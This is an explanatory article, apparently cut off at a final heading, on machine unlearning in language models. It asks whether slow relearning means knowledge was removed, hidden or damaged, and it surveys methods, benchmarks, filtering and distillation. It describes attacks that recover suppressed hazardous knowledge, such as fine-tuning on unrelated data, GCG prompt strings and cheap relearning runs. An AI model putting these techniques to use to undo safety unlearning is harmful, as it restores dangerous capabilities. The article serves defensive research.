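# Why some unlearned models relearn slowly: removed knowledge, hidden knowledge or a damaged model

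## What do unlearning, relearning and weak relearning mean?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose a specific part of what it learned without changing its other abilities. Most current work concerns large language models, which learn from large collections of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). What a model learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A developer can't delete a document from the weights as easily as from a database, because the numbers that help the model recall one document also help it with many others.

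Developers want to use unlearning anyway, for reasons that *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) groups under privacy, copyright and safety. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets people demand the deletion of their personal data. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that this creates a need for deletion from trained models too. For copyright, they cite the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. The safety concern is that someone might use hazardous knowledge from a model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, to do harm. This concern is greatest for models whose developers publish the weights. A company that serves a model from its own computers can screen the questions and answers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model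 without that screening, so the protection has to be in the weights themselves.

The most direct way to unlearn documents is to remove them from the training data and train a new model from scratch, but this usually takes too much computing power. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this exact unlearning. The forget set is the documents or facts that the model should lose, and the retain set is the data on which its behaviour should not change. A reference model is a comparable model that never had the target knowledge, and the ideal one is a model retrained without the forget set.

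Ren and colleagues build their formal definition on this ideal. If p* is the output distribution of the retrained model (the probabilities it gives to possible answers) and pᵤ is that of the model after unlearning, the task is to find the pᵤ that minimizes D(pᵤ, p*), where D is some measure of distance between distributions. The unlearned model should therefore reveal as little as it can about the forget set and still answer everything else properly. This definition covers only outputs. Most of the difficulty with relearning arises because two models could give matching answers to every question and still have different weights, so a little further training might lead them to give quite different answers.

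Retraining is rarely an option in practice, and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) describes full retraining as generally infeasible for large language models. Deletion requests also arrive one at a time. Lee and colleagues give the example of a GDPR request from Alice and another from Bob 31 days later. A developer with 30 days to comply cannot handle the two together, so would need two complete training runs. To remove a whole topic such as virology, a developer would also have to decide which documents to leave out, because the relevant knowledge is not confined to a labelled set. Developers therefore use approximate methods, which start from the original model and alter its weights. The result is called the unlearned model, whether or not the knowledge is gone.

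### Five methods

Ordinary training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Gradient ascent instead changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, L(forget), which makes the correct answers less likely. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) lists it among the most widely used unlearning methods. Because the loss has no upper limit, the method has no natural stopping point and can severely damage abilities it was not meant to affect. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient ascent and three related methods and found that models could produce gibberish after as few as two passes through the forget set. One answer about an invented author's career broke down into repetitions of the word "running".

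Gradient difference adds a retain term to the objective, minimising −L(forget) + L(retain). This raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. Maini and colleagues found that methods with access to retain data did better than those without it, but only partly protected the knowledge they were meant to keep. When they used gradient difference to remove 5% of their invented authors from Llama-2-7B, performance on the other invented authors also fell sharply, while general world knowledge hardly changed.

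Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model to avoid the answers in the forget set. If p is the probability that the model now gives to such an answer and p₀ is the probability under the original model, the loss is −(2/β) log σ(−β log(p/p₀)). Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that Lee and colleagues fix at 0.1. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by 2σ(β log(p/p₀)). This factor equals 1 at the start, when p = p₀, and shrinks towards 0 as p falls, so NPO makes smaller updates for answers that are already unlikely. The factor shrinks slowly. At β = 0.1, the probability of a complete answer has to drop ten-billion-fold before the factor reaches about 0.18. According to Ren and colleagues, NPO's inventors proved that it diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

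Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, where the three methods above work on its output probabilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick a layer and a random direction u, which they hold fixed. They then train the model so that hazardous text produces activations close to c·u, with c setting their size. A second term keeps the activations on harmless text near their original values. With h for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original, the loss is

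‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²,

where α sets the weight of the second term. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the topic comes up. Li and colleagues change only three layers this way, and they concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

Task-vector subtraction needs no special loss. The developer trains a copy of the original model further on the forget set, to strengthen its knowledge of the material, then subtracts the original weights from the copy's. Subtracting this difference, usually scaled, from the original weights gives the unlearned model. The idea is that reversing the weight change that adds the knowledge will remove it. In tests of eight methods, Lee and colleagues found task vectors and NPO especially effective against memorised text and facts, but both sharply reduced the models' general usefulness.

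Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by what their designers intend. Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and task vectors are meant to remove knowledge, while RMU is meant only to suppress the behaviour. This sorting is useful, but a method meant to remove knowledge may merely hide it, and Ren and colleagues review evidence that many do.

### The benchmarks

Three benchmarks recur in this literature.

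| Benchmark | What the model should lose | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry | 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options, so chance is 25% |
| TOFU | Facts about some of 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each | Comparison with a model that never saw those authors, plus tests of what remains |
| MUSE | BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books | Six criteria, including memorised text, privacy leakage and general usefulness |

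Almost any WMDP result needs to be compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When Li and colleagues used RMU on Zephyr-7B, another seven-billion-weight model, its score on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, a little above that level. Its average score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, though it did much worse on introductory virology. A score near chance shows that the model no longer picks the right option, but not why.

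That is easier to answer with TOFU, because its fictional authors appear nowhere else. Maini and colleagues could therefore produce a proper reference model with little computation by fine-tuning a second model on the retain authors alone. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on a small, chosen set of data. WMDP doesn't allow such a clean comparison, because its subject matter appears throughout the web. Ataee and Triantafillou distinguish between undoing the influence of particular data, which is roughly the task in TOFU, and removing a broad concept or capability, which is the task in WMDP.

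### Relearning, strong and weak

Relearning means fine-tuning an unlearned model and measuring whether the target knowledge returns. Anyone with the weights and modest computing power can do it, and some companies sell fine-tuning of models whose weights they keep private. Relearning is therefore both an attack and a natural test of whether unlearning worked.

If the fine-tuning data contain the answers being tested, the model may simply learn them afresh, as any model would. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, avoided this by leaving out the facts they meant to test, called held-out facts. For example, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author in TOFU, wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After gradient ascent, a model asked to complete the pair answered "Tensor Law". Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned it on questions and answers that mentioned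 only *Promise by the Seine*, and it correctly answered *Le Petit Sultan*. The new data did not include that title, so some trace of it must have survived unlearning.

The same experiments also showed weak relearning, which is slow or small recovery of the target knowledge under a stated fine-tuning budget. After light unlearning, the missing keywords came back in over 70% of cases, but recovery became harder as Hu and colleagues pushed the unlearning further. A fine-tuning budget is a given set of examples, number of steps and learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). The definition includes a budget because enough training on the forget set itself would teach the material to almost any working model. The choice of measure can also make recovery look weaker or stronger than it is.

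### Three explanations

The usual interpretation of weak relearning is removal, meaning that unlearning succeeded and the knowledge is no longer in the weights. If so, the model should learn the target material about as fast as a reference model that never saw it. Teaching it half the facts should not bring back the other half, unless the reference model could also infer that half from the facts taught.

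The knowledge may also still be in the weights, even though neither ordinary prompts nor the fine-tuning used in the test brought it out. This is retained knowledge, and it is like a name on the tip of the tongue that a different cue can bring back. If the model has retained the knowledge, some other method, perhaps a differently worded question or other training data, should bring out facts that nobody retaught.

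Another possible explanation is structural damage. Unlearning may have harmed the model's general representations or its ability to learn, well beyond the target. Such a model should be slow to learn everything, including new material unrelated to the forget set, such as the rules of a newly invented card game. Using such material to test for this damage is called a control task.

All three can occur together in one model. Unlearning could erase some facts, leave others hidden, and slow all later learning. Damage can also be local enough for a general test to miss it. Ataee and Triantafillou applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B and measured perplexity, which rises as a model finds text harder to predict. Perplexity rose by a factor of around ten thousand on the hazardous text and around a hundred on neighbouring text from the same fields, which the model was supposed to keep. It did not change on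 Wikipedia text, so a test on Wikipedia alone would have missed both increases. These figures measure prediction, not the speed of learning, so they do not prove structural damage in the full sense.

Removal is probably also the least common of the outcomes. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* compares several unlearning methods across models and kinds of data, checking whether a little fine-tuning reverses the forgetting and whether the model has broken down. It finds that irreversible forgetting that leaves the model in working order is exceptionally hard to achieve, although it reports one apparent case. This is some reason not to assume removal by default when a relearning test fails to bring the knowledge back.

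A hypothetical developer plans to publish the weights of a capable model. Unlearning lowers its score on hazardous biology from 64% to 30%. The safety team then fine-tunes it on biology papers for a few hundred steps, the score rises only to 33%, and the developer releases the weights because of this result. If the knowledge is gone, the decision may well be sound, because a malicious user has to find the dangerous material elsewhere and teach it to the model, as with any model that never had it. If the knowledge is only hidden, the first person to try a different learning rate or different papers may get most of it back, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. If the model was too damaged to learn much in a few hundred steps, the test measured that damage, and it can't predict what would happen if a more patient user first repaired the model on ordinary text and then tried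 the biology again.

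## How is relearning measured, and which choices make it look weak?

The hypothetical safety team judged its model by a rise from 30% to 33%. Whether that counts as weak relearning depends on the measure, the fine-tuning data and how the team scored the answers.

### Gain, final accuracy and savings

Relearning can be measured by final accuracy, which is the model's accuracy after fine-tuning, or by gain, which is final accuracy minus the accuracy before fine-tuning. These two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a model scores 64% on hazardous biology. One unlearning method lowers its score to 25%, producing model A, and another lowers it to 40%, producing model B. The same fine-tuning then raises A to 45% and B to 50%. B resisted relearning better by gain, because it gained 10 points while A gained 20, but A resisted better by final accuracy, because it ended with the lower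 score.

Final accuracy is the better guide to misuse, since it describes the model an attacker ends up with. Gain measures the effect of fine-tuning, but it favours methods that unlearned little, because a model that lost few points has few to regain. Dividing the gain by the points lost partly corrects for this. Model A regained 51% of its lost points (20 of 39), and model B regained 42% (10 of 24).

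Both measures depend on when the tester stops training. The tester can instead fix a target score and count the steps the model needs to reach it. A count of 50 steps means little by itself, because some facts are easy enough for any model to learn in 50 steps. Savings therefore compares the count with that of the reference model:

S = (T_ref − T_u) / T_ref

S is 1 − T_u/T_ref, where T_u is the number of steps the unlearned model needs to reach the threshold and T_ref is the number the reference model needs with the same data and settings. If the reference model takes 200 steps and the unlearned model takes 50, S is 0.75, meaning the unlearned model needed 75% fewer steps. If both take 200 steps, S is 0, as expected if the knowledge was removed. If the unlearned model takes 300, S is −0.5, meaning it learned the material more slowly than a model that never had it. That suggests structural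 damage or training resistance, in which the shape of the loss or the weights slows learning on the target, whether or not any knowledge was removed.

Savings can be 0 even when the model retains knowledge, because damage can offset the effect of that knowledge. If the reference model takes 200 steps, retained knowledge might have cut the unlearned model's training to 100 steps while damage doubled the number of steps it needs to learn anything. It would then also take 200 steps, so savings would be 0. The threshold has to be above both models' starting scores, and the reference model has to be able to reach it. On held-out facts the reference model may never do so, because it isn't trained on them, which leaves T_ref undefined. For those tests, it makes more sense to compare the two models' final accuracy.

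The idea of savings goes back at least to 1885, when the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and learned them again. He often needed less time the second time, even for lists he could no longer recite, and he used the time saved as a measure of what his memory had kept. His baseline was his own first attempt, whereas in unlearning the baseline is the reference model.

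Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* why neural networks need a test of this kind. In their example, a system for recognising handwritten digits that no longer gives 9 as an answer might still hold everything it learned about 9s and just suppress the output. They therefore require that any measurement of the network's weights look the same as it would on a network trained without the data to be forgotten.

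*Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), the follow-up to *Eternal Sunshine*, measures relearning speed by relearn time, which it defines as the first epoch (one pass through the training data) at which the loss on the forget set drops below the original model's loss on it. The experiments used small image classifiers that learned 500 images and then had to forget 25 of them. The target for each method was the relearn time of a network that never saw those 25 images, so the longest time was not necessarily the best. Training further on the other images, in the hope that the network would forget the 25, did badly on relearn time and on all the other measures.

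Retraining a classifier on 475 images takes almost no compute, but retraining a large language model takes a lot. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should still tie any claim of unlearning to an explicit reference model, or to the best approximation they can get. Studies on WMDP usually have neither, so they report gain or final accuracy, and readers have to work out how much any model would have learned from the same data.

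### What the fine-tuning data can show

Fine-tuning on the forget set is the harshest test and the most difficult to interpret, because it teaches the target material directly. Only the model's speed of improvement, compared with a reference model's, can show that it had retained some of that material.

Recovery of held-out facts is much better evidence that a model retained knowledge. The fine-tuning data can come from the same subject, as when Hu and colleagues recovered *Le Petit Sultan*, or from a distant one. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn the answers to business questions, then recovered them by fine-tuning on subjects such as chemistry.

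Testers can also fine-tune on the retain set. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind by Łucki and colleagues. RMU had lowered a model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. The model regained 94% of the points it had lost, and five examples could hardly have taught it hundreds of answers.

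Training on unrelated text gives the clearest evidence of hidden knowledge when the model recovers what it had unlearned, because the text contains nothing about the target. Failure to recover it is much weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed, since the training may have barely changed the relevant weights.

Fan, Wang and colleagues' benchmark study, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2027, first posted in 2025), shows how much the choice of fine-tuning data can change how strong relearning looks. They tested twelve unlearning methods on WMDP with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. For in-domain relearning, they fine-tuned on the forget set, and for out-of-domain fine-tuning they used three unrelated datasets. The larger model's accuracy on the hazardous questions was as follows:

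| Stage | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 36% | 32% |
| After school maths problems (GSM8K) | 60% | 32% |
| After judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 70% | 35% |
| After classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) | 53% | 36% |
| After the forget set | 69% | 79% |

RMU gained 47 points from the forget set but at most 4 from unrelated data. NPO gained 33 points from the forget set and between 17 and 34 from unrelated data. A tester who had only the maths problems would call RMU more robust and might conclude that it had removed the knowledge, while one who had only the forget set would prefer NPO. Gain and final accuracy give the same ranking in every row, so the disagreement comes entirely from the choice of data.

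The NPO column is good evidence that the knowledge survived, since maths problems contain no virology. It is less useful for comparing kinds of data, because Fan and colleagues' protocol uses 400 examples from the forget set (100 steps of 4) and 8,000 from each unrelated dataset (250 steps of 32). MNLI may have matched the forget set only because the protocol used 20 times as many examples of it.

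NPO's smaller recovery on the forget set is also hard to attribute to better unlearning. Before any fine-tuning, the NPO model scored 0% on the maths problems and 14% on a test of following instructions, while the RMU model scored 90% and 45%. Fan and colleagues suggest that models unlearned with NPO and similar methods may resist adversarial prompts because they generate text poorly. This damage could also have slowed relearning, though their experiment doesn't test that.

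### Wording and topic

Unequal numbers of training steps can make text about the forgotten topic look better at reviving knowledge than it is. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, compared fine-tuning data of high, medium and low relevance and found that more relevant data recovered more knowledge. Yoon and colleagues noticed that the datasets differed in size, so BLUR's one epoch of training on each gave the larger ones more updates. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps, most of the advantage of relevant data disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, even *Lorem ipsum*, the meaningless Latin used as filler text, worked about as well as passages about Harry.

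The score in that comparison was ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the original model's. A model could score higher by recovering ordinary phrasing without the facts. Yoon and colleagues used a stricter measure in their main experiment. They took a Llama-2-7B model trained on all 200 TOFU authors and made it unlearn ten of them. For the test, they gave the model details such as an author's place and date of birth, asked for the full name, and counted an answer only if it contained that exact name.

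They then fine-tuned on two kinds of data. The same-topic set asked other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The same-form set asked for full names, as the test did, but about different authors, such as Hsiao Yun-Hwa of Taipei. To measure similarity of form, Yoon and colleagues used

similarity = 1 − d / L,

where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one sentence into the other and L is the length of the longer sentence. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the same-form set and 0.23 for the same-topic set.

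The same-form set brought back more names than the same-topic set after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, a method that trains the model to diverge from the original on the forget set. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the same-form data restored names within a few updates, while fine-tuning on the same-topic data recovered nothing, however long it went on, even though that data contained the missing names.

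Yoon and colleagues also ran a control that many studies lack. They took a model that had never been trained on the ten authors, fine-tuned it on both sets, and checked it five times over 47 steps. It produced none of the names, so the names that returned in the unlearned models must already have been in their weights.

Yoon and colleagues base their explanation on TOFU's repetitive wording. Many answers open with a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is", and only the last few words hold the fact. They measured the loss on the two parts separately and found that unlearning raised it more on the stock phrase than on the name. The model had mostly lost the ability to begin the answer. Training on questions of the same form restored the phrase, and the model could then produce the name. Consistent with this, the gradients (the directions in which training changes the weights)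 from the same-form data pointed in nearly the same direction as those from the forgotten questions. The gradients from the same-topic data were much less aligned with them.

They then paraphrased the forget set into varied wordings before unlearning. After that, 50 steps of gradient ascent were enough to stop any name returning under the same-form fine-tuning, and the model kept more of its other knowledge. The loss also rose about equally on names and phrasing, which suggests that the unlearning reached the names themselves. But paraphrasing also cut the similarity between the fine-tuning questions and the forget set from 0.45 to 0.22. Some of the new resistance may come only from this mismatch, and a differently worded fine-tuning set might still bring names back.

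### Tests that supply the answer

Relearning can also look stronger than it is. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the authors described in TOFU, ten for each. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on others. The authors are unconnected, so learning about one should not help with questions about another, but accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 had no forgotten knowledge to recover, so it must have learned some pattern in how the questions or their options were written.

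A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would probably report hidden knowledge. In Yoon and colleagues' control, the model that never saw the authors stayed at 0%, but it had to write its own answers instead of choosing among four options. A model can choose correctly by noticing that right answers tend to look a certain way, which doesn't help it produce the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Held-out facts are therefore safer to test with free answers, and a reference model is needed either way.

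Feng and colleagues raise a similar worry about prompts found by enhanced GCG, an automated search for a string of about 100 tokens that draws out unlearned knowledge when placed before a question. They estimate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits of information, and that 1,430 bits are enough to specify the answers to 55% of WMDP's biology questions, roughly the score that Łucki and colleagues reached with this attack. This shows only that the string could hold the answers.

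Feng and colleagues' experiment is more persuasive. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the test questions until it overfitted to them, then used seven questions to search for a string on that copy. Putting the string before the questions raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried over answers from the copy or made the model better at multiple-choice questions. Either way, the gain did not come from reversing unlearning, because the ordinary model had not been unlearned. The researchers propose that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may put into the model.

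### Weak relearning that comes from the test

A relearning test that is too generous can make removed knowledge look retained. When relearning is weak, the more important concern is that a poor test can miss knowledge the model still has, which would make any unlearning method look successful.

Relearning can look weak because the training budget is too small. If a normal model needs 200 steps to learn anything noticeable from the chosen data, a 50-step test will show little relearning in almost any model without a large head start. But more training does not always increase recovery. When Yoon and colleagues tested their models after every step, recovery rose and fell, sometimes peaking mid-run, so they report the highest score within the budget. This is sensible if the reference model is scored the same way, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

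Unsuitable data can have the same effect. The RMU model in Fan and colleagues' study hardly relearned when trained on maths, and Yoon and colleagues' models often failed to relearn from questions that were about the right authors but in the wrong form. Format also matters for WMDP. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned from long documents, and fine-tuned each on both formats. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An outside tester who doesn't know which format the developer used would have to try several.

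The learning rate can also decide the result. If it is too low, the weights barely change within the training budget, and if it is too high, training can damage the model before the knowledge comes back. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, recovered forgotten names faster than training all the weights did. A test that used only their full training setup would therefore have shown weaker relearning in the same model. They attributed LoRA's advantage to the small number of weights it changes, but they also used a learning rate fifty times higher for LoRA (0.0001) than for full training (0.000002). LoRA normally needs a higher rate, but the difference makes it unclear how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the learning rate.

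The method of marking multiple-choice questions can hide recovery. A tester can take the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model gives the highest probability, or compare the probabilities of the full text of each option. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models that had unlearned WMDP's biology material and marked them both ways. The models tended to return to the original score when marked by letter but not when marked by text, and the gap was especially clear for NPO. It isn't obvious which result to trust. Marking by letter may raise the score of a model that is merely good at multiple choice, while marking by text may lower the score of a model that still knows the fact but has lost its usual phrasing. If a tester reports only one score, readers can't see that the result depends on the marking method.

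Finally, a model may relearn weakly because unlearning barely changed it. Suppose model C falls from 64% to 62% after unlearning and rises to 63% after fine-tuning. Its gain is 1 point, far below A's 20, so a ranking that favors small gains would put C first even though it had almost nothing to recover. TRIAGE, Ataee and Triantafillou's evaluation, has a separate class for models that unlearning did not change. C's high final accuracy also reveals the problem, as does savings if the threshold is 65%, because C starts only three points below the threshold while the reference model would have to learn the subject to reach it.

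## How does a model relearn when the knowledge is truly gone?

A model can still learn a fact that has been removed from it. A model that never read about a virus can learn about it from papers, and a model that has completely lost that knowledge should be able to do the same. A learning curve plots a model's score against the number of fine-tuning steps. If unlearning only removed the target knowledge, the unlearned model's curve should start at the same low score as the reference model's and rise at the same rate.

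Removal therefore predicts a flat line only if the reference model's line is also flat. The safety team's model rose from 30% to 33%, and how to interpret that rise depends on how much a reference model improves when given the same papers and the same number of steps. If the reference model also rises by about three points, the result fits removal. If it rises to 45%, something other than missing knowledge is slowing the unlearned model's relearning, because the reference model lacks that knowledge too. If it stays at 30%, the unlearned model's extra three points may be a first sign of retained knowledge.

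The reference model still knows ordinary biology, understands English and can answer multiple-choice questions, all of which help it learn about pathogens. Its learning curve has to be measured because nobody can predict it from the model's ignorance of the target alone.

### Models that never saw the material

One way to measure this is to filter the knowledge out of the data before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all the data, and removed documents related to hazardous biology before training the others. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge.

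O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training far longer than models with safeguards added after training, which in earlier studies usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models were slow because they had to learn a large technical subject from the beginning, not because anyone had trained them to resist fine-tuning. A test of a few hundred steps covers only the start of that learning, so the safety team's small gain is about what we would expect if the knowledge had been removed, though hidden knowledge or damage to the model could also produce it.

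*Deep Ignorance* also reports that fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia articles instead did not change their scores on hazardous biology. Circuit breaking, a method that alters a trained model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does, quickly lost its effect under the same training. Wikipedia text could revive the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, but the filtered models lacked that knowledge.

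The other test used 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, but models with circuit breaking still did badly. This ability to use the abstract is a weakness of filtering for developers, because an attacker can supply the documents. It is also a useful sign when explaining weak relearning, since a model that has lost only the facts should still be able to answer questions from a text that contains them.

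Even a reference model's score can rise without the model learning any true facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they built sets of questions that are harder to answer by guessing. They also wrote deliberately false versions of the biology papers and expected training on them to suppress the knowledge further, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions.

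A filtered model catches up when it is given enough suitable data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models, which learn to predict hidden amino acids in a sequence much as a language model predicts words. They trained models of five sizes, each with and without viral proteins, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins left out of their training data. At every size, the filtered model reached the unfiltered model's level with a modest amount of computing.

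The amount of compute needed to relearn varied greatly with model size. On one group of viral proteins, the model with 150 million parameters needed between 0.29 and 0.44 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The model with 650 million needed 4.1 to 4.6, and the one with 3 billion needed 14 to 24, which would cost between $47 and $79 in rented computing time. The model with 35 million parameters had already caught up at the first check, after 500 steps, even though it had not been trained on the proteins before. A tester who saw such a quick rise in an unlearned model, and had no reference model, would probably take it as proof of hidden knowledge. The small model also had less to regain, because filtering harms small models less, which is another reason to use a reference model of the same size.

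Removal gives little protection against someone who has the right data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not very many, but argue that the data are harder to get. Producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material might require even more expertise.

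### Matching the reference model's answers

Ren and colleagues' definition of unlearning asks only that the unlearned model's outputs match those of a retrained model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that meets this standard also relearns like the retrained one. They call the retrained model an oracle and the experiment oracle matching. (Their own term "reference model" means the original model.)

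The experiments used two settings small enough to train every model from scratch. In the language setting, the original model had 100 million parameters and was trained on about a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The reference model was trained only on the English. In the arithmetic setting, the original model had 300 million parameters and learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division from equations and word problems, mixed with English text. The reference model learned only addition and subtraction, with more English text replacing the multiplication and division data.

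The next step was distillation, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. If the teacher gives token x the probability p(x) and the student gives it q(x), the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero only when the student and the teacher give every token the same probability. Lee, Foote and colleagues made the original model the student and the reference model the teacher, and trained on both the retain and the forget material until the loss was close to zero. The original model now predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never read any, and made much the same mistakes. As a control, they also distilled the reference model into a new student that started from random weights.

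They then fine-tuned all three models on the forget set for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001. They checked the models every five steps and recorded the best result an attacker could have reached by each point. After matching, the original model quickly relearned Korean, as well as multiplication and division. The reference model and the new student learned much more slowly, and at almost the same rate as each other. The original model was faster at every learning rate, so the result doesn't depend on a particular choice of rate.

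All three models gave nearly identical outputs before fine-tuning, so the original model's advantage must have come from its weights. The new student rules out the possibility that distillation simply makes models easier to teach. It had even processed the same Korean text as the original model during distillation, but it learned to copy the reference model's poor predictions about that text, which gave it no visible head start.

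This is strong evidence that matching outputs does not mean the knowledge has been removed. It doesn't show what the original model kept, which could have been Korean words, Korean grammar, or only a useful way of representing Korean letters. Korean also made up half of the original model's training data, whereas a few documents about one person would make up a tiny fraction and might leave traces that are fainter or easier to erase.

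### Starting again from new weights

A developer who already had a reference model would not need to unlearn anything. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore repeated the distillation with an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. They produced the teachers with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens when given forget data. In the arithmetic setting, it cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized student of the same size, using as many updates as the original training.

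The unlearned models relearned quickly, as the matched original had. Their distilled students relearned much more slowly, and in some cases their curves came close to the reference model's. The weakest result was for RMU in the arithmetic setting, where the student relearned more slowly than the unlearned model but still much faster than the reference. The RMU teacher had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 7% of multiplications and divisions right. Lee, Foote and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when the teacher balances keeping and forgetting poorly. A teacher that still solves some multiplications can also pass some of that ability to its student.

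This procedure is called Unlearn-and-Distill. It requires less labelling than filtering and retraining, because the unlearning step needs labels for less than 0.01% of the training data, while a filter has to classify all of it. It saves little computing, since the student model has to be trained from scratch.

To reduce that cost, they tried damaging the unlearned model instead of discarding its weights altogether. If θ stands for the weights of the unlearned model and N for random noise of the kind used to start a new network, the student begins from

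(1 − α)θ + αβN.

The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old weights to replace, and β scales the noise. At α = 0 the student is the unlearned model itself, and at α = 1 and β = 1 it is a completely new network. The unlearned model then serves as the teacher, and the student, its damaged copy, is trained to match the teacher's outputs. Training stops when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data. The paper calls this method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs.

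Lee, Foote and colleagues measured its robustness as

R = (P_UNDO − P_unlearn) / (P_ref − P_unlearn),

where each P is a model's performance on the forget material after relearning. R is 0 if UNDO resists relearning no better than unlearning alone, and 1 if it matches the reference model. In the Korean tests, R rose roughly in line with the computing spent, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, meaningful gains began only at about α = 0.55. Changing β made much less difference. At α = 0.6, the repair took about 35% of the pretraining data in the language setting and 20% in the arithmetic one. The strongest setting matched the reference model's robustness at 60–80% of the computing cost of retraining, so a developer who wants full removal this way still pays most of the price of a new model.

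UNDO is harder to judge on WMDP. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, which Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens, but they were able to repair the model with only 300 million, or 0.015% as many. The repaired model's score on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, fell from 55% to 49% at α = 0.25, to 37% at α = 0.35, and to 25%, the score expected from guessing, at α = 0.6. They therefore used α = 0.25, and found that UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning, but overall balanced forgetting and general ability only about as well as rival methods.

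They attribute the lost ability to too little repair training, which is plausible because the repair set was small. But nobody has a version of Gemma-2-2B that never saw the hazardous material. Without that model's learning curve to compare against, we can't tell how much of the extra resistance to relearning came from removing the knowledge and how much came from the damage that lowered the MMLU score.

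### A head start too small to notice

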